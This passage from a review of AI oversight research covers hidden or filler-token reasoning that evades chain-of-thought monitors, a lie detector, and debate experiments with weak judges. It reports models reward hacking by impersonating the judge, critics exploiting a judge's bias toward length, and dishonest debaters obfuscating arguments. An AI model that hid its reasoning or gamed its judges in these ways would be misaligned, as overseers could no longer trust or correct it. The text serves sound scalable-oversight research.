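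The decoding method worked on tasks chosen because their intermediate steps are simple items such as numbers or cities. A goal or an intention to deceive would be harder to decode, and the models were not trying to hide anything. The method also needs full access to the model, so outside researchers can't use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT.

Models can also produce useful filler themselves. When given examples and told not to reason in words, a newer model, Kimi K2.5, wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 46% when the filler was counting from 1 to 25. A supervisor reading the output would see only those numbers and an answer.

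### Reasoning without visible text in late 2026

Models have also become much better at solving problems without writing out their working. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested this before new models were released and discussed the trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Earlier models solved problems that would take at most about 6 minutes. These times are estimates for people, and the models answer far faster.

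Part of the cause seems to be general progress in training. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity. A base model has been trained only to predict text, and lower perplexity means that it predicts better. draganover (2026) collects further evidence for this link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. Developers aim directly for better prediction at this stage of training, so they could not easily avoid improving reasoning without a chain of thought unless they gave up some of the progress.

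Wang and colleagues also found that some changes to a model's architecture improve reasoning without written text. A loop, in which a model runs some of its layers more than once for each token, would weaken Sachan's argument about depth, because the number of layers would no longer limit how many dependent steps the model can do without writing anything.

GPT-6 Astra reportedly has such a design. *astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI attributes the difficulty of monitoring the model's reasoning to its greater capabilities, not to this design. If OpenAI is right, avoiding loops would not be enough to keep a model's reasoning visible.

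### Comments on a lie detector

Another way to check a model is to question it after it has answered. Sachan comments on a lie detector that does this. He doesn't name the paper it comes from, but it is probably *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), by Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues, since that paper's method matches the one he discusses.

Sachan suspected that GPT-3.5 inverts its default "no" after a lie. If so, the detector only has to learn that "yes" is a sign of lying, whatever the question. He wished the paper had stated that the model's default answers mostly matched the ones the detector treated as honest.

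Such a detector could still be useful for models that behave this way. But it might miss a lie that doesn't change the model's other answers, or wrongly flag an honest model that inverts its answers for another reason.

Sachan also observed that the detector did worse on datasets from Miles Turpin and colleagues, who had shown that a hint in a prompt can sway a model's answer without appearing in its stated reasoning. He asked whether the researchers had tried choosing questions or adjusting the detector's weights specifically for those datasets, to see whether the technique would work there.

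## Experiments on debate between language models with weaker judges

A supervisor who cannot check a model's answer alone might be able to judge it with help from a second model. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 to train AI systems by having them debate copies of themselves, with the judge's verdict as the reward. They assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the original version, the debaters narrow their dispute until the judge has to check only one small part.

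In two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues, reading a debate of one or two turns did not significantly help human judges answer hard questions about a text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a story that the judge could not read. Debate helped the judges when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4.

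Khan and colleagues also hid the story from the judge, and they got debate between language models to work. Sachan helped build the infrastructure for their paper, which won a best paper award at ICML 2024, a major machine-learning conference.

### Debating a story the judge cannot read

The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Khan and colleagues used science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens. They kept only questions answered correctly by every reader with unlimited time but by fewer than half of those given 45 seconds. In each debate, one side argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one.

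The debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously in each of three rounds. They could read the earlier rounds and quote the story. A program checked each quotation against the text and marked it as verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only verified ones. In a debate about how a narrator sees a man posing as an alien, one debater quoted the line "Good-by, Mr. Gorb" to support the claim that the narrator is unimpressed.

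The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks it questions. They ran consultancy with both answers to every question, so the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Because model judges tend to favour longer arguments, they limited both procedures to 900 words, with 150 per round for each debater or 300 per round for a consultant.

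The researchers recruited 30 human judges and kept 21. They selected judges by how well the judges agreed with one another and explained their decisions, without using the correct answers. The main human test used 47 questions and produced 953 judgements.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
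| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story reached 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between having no help and having the text. Letting human judges ask the debaters questions did not help, which surprised the researchers. The judges were more accurate when they were confident. Discarding judgements below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

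The judges' mistakes help explain why debate did better than consultancy. In 74% of the mistaken consultancy judgements, the judge failed to get key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. A judge who hears no contrary evidence from a consultant cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. In a debate, the opposing debater has a reason to present that evidence. Most mistakes in debate happened because the debater arguing for the right answer chose poor quotations.

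### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Developers can count how often a debater wins even if they don't know the right answers. Khan and colleagues have two debaters each argue for both answers in turn, and call the one that wins more than half of their debates more persuasive. Switching answers prevents a debater from looking strong just because it was assigned the easier one.

They ran a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four language models with different settings, and converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the predicted chance that the first one wins is

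1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives about 64%.

The main way to raise a debater's rating was best-of-N sampling, in which the debater writes several versions of an argument, such as 16, and another model picks the one most likely to convince a judge. Like the judge, this second model cannot read the story. The method changes which argument the debater uses but does not train the debater.

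Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions. The judge chose correctly more often when the debater had a higher rating. More persuasive consultants, however, made the judge less accurate.

Khan and colleagues think that selecting the arguments a judge is likely to approve of helps a debater more when it defends the truth. Stronger debaters also used more verified quotations. For consultants, they suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for right answers and bad at arguing for wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve arguments for wrong answers, partly by finding deceptive ones. Consultants also had no opponent to expose the deception.

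The consultancy result for model judges is less impressive than it looks, because the judge was very easy to persuade. It believed the consultant about 90% of the time, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, an October 2024 talk by a researcher who worked on a follow-up study. A judge that believes 94% of correct consultants and 86% of incorrect ones is right only 54% of the time. Human judges were harder to mislead, but they also did better with debate.

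In a smaller test, human judges were less accurate when the debaters were weaker models, as the theory predicts. But two of these models produced very similar results despite being 139 Elo points apart. The ratings came from model judges, so they may be only a rough guide to what persuades people.

### Objections to the experiment

The judges were at a disadvantage because they couldn't see the text, but a future supervisor may be unable to follow the arguments themselves. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their early trials suggest that it matters. When GPT-4 debated general-knowledge questions with the weaker Claude 2 as judge, Claude 2 did no better than it did alone. Khan and colleagues suspected that it was too poor at weighing arguments and recommended trying again with newer models.

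They had also tried debate without hidden information, using the same model as debaters and judge. It was less accurate than other ways of prompting the model on nine of ten standard tests. Debaters often gave up when they had to defend a wrong answer. This was less common on QuALITY because a long story contains quotations that can support either side. They chose QuALITY for the successful experiment partly because it suited debate.

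The verified quotations helped too. Without them, a debater could invent a different plot and the judge could not tell. When the researchers removed the quotations, model judges became less accurate, and when they kept only the quotations, accuracy rose above its usual level. They argue that useful debates should rest on evidence the judge can check, such as experimental data in physics, although this excludes things a model learned in training but cannot cite.

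Another limitation was that RLHF had made the debaters lean towards honesty. In the forum discussion of the paper, a reader suggested using models without this training. A co-author replied that the team had tried the GPT-4 base model, but it was very bad at following instructions.

Another reader was surprised that the more persuasive debaters had not been trained to persuade. The reply was that best-of-N sampling reasonably approximates a moderate amount of reinforcement learning, though real training could push models much further. This gap is important because stronger pressure to win might teach models to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

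Ryan Greenblatt liked the paper but thought its abstract overstated the result. He wanted it to specify that debate helped on QuALITY, with debaters who knew more than otherwise similar judges. A co-author agreed to add caveats, and the published abstract names the dataset. Someone else objected to the title and suggested changing "leads" to "led", so that it would describe the experiments rather than a general law. Greenblatt thought the title was fine.

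### Judges with nothing hidden from them

Zachary Kenton and colleagues soon used weaker models to judge debates between stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). When the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Judges tended to become more accurate as the debaters became more capable.

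The difference between the judge and its helper may explain some of these mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The judge could see the problem and the solution. Its score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Compared with consultancy, adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.

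The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This rule is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique worked about as well as a longer exchange. Their setup was less adversarial than the one in the 2024 paper because the critic was free to agree with the solution. Their consultant defended only answers it had produced itself, which makes consultancy a fairer comparison because the model does not have to defend an answer it would reject.

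People may benefit more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%.

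The results for model judges varied widely. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72% to 48%. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but Carro and colleagues found no significant gain from any way of combining model judges. Developers who want to automate judging can't assume that a result with human judges will also hold for models.

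It might also be better not to make the models argue for fixed positions. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models that disagree look for the exact point where they differ, and either can change its answer. On expert-level questions, weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. But Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason honestly, so the method is no safer than debate if a model is trying to deceive its supervisor.

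### Training models to debate

Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a training method, so the more direct test is to reward models for winning. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen and colleagues did this using QuALITY stories hidden from the judge. The judge was a model trained to give well-calibrated probabilities, which addressed the problem of a judge that believes almost any consultant. Debate was the only procedure in which stronger models made the judge significantly more accurate. The strongest alternative, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people's existing beliefs affect oversight, was double consultancy, in which the judge sees separate arguments for both answers.

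In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a smaller, weaker model as the judge that provided rewards. They used the correct answers only to measure progress, not to set rewards. When the model simply wrote solutions for the judge, it learned to cheat. Late in training, almost all of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's scores kept rising while the solutions became less accurate.

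The researchers then added a critic, played by the same model, which earned more when the judge rejected the solution. This largely stopped the decline:

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the right answers | 77.3% |

The gain in peak accuracy was small, but accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters more because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

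The result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic soon won almost every time by writing long critiques, which exploited the same preference for length that Khan and colleagues had found in their judges. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections.

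Another of their experiments bears on the assumption that truth has an advantage. They rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whatever it was. A model trained to classify the same solutions learned to do so accurately, but the critic improved only slowly, so being able to identify the correct verdict was not enough to convince the judge of it.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, returned to best-of-N sampling in 2026 as a stand-in for training that needs less compute. On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, but choosing the most damaging critiques gave no significant further gain. The tests covered only 28 questions in three domains, and sampling cannot show whether a model would learn a trick that works on every question.

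### Misleading style and hidden flaws

Debaters could learn to exploit people's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories. Changing the style of one side's arguments shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had kept only altered debates that swayed at least one model judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. But training a model to win would push it to find this kind of argument.

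A debate can also fail when the judge has no such biases. In the obfuscated-arguments problem, a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into so many steps that its opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a procedure in which one model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability without having to locate the mistake.

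The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computation. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the estimated probabilities don't change the conclusion. The procedure rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it cannot distinguish them from deceptive ones. Some true claims may have no stable argument, so a supervisor could not use this method to verify them.
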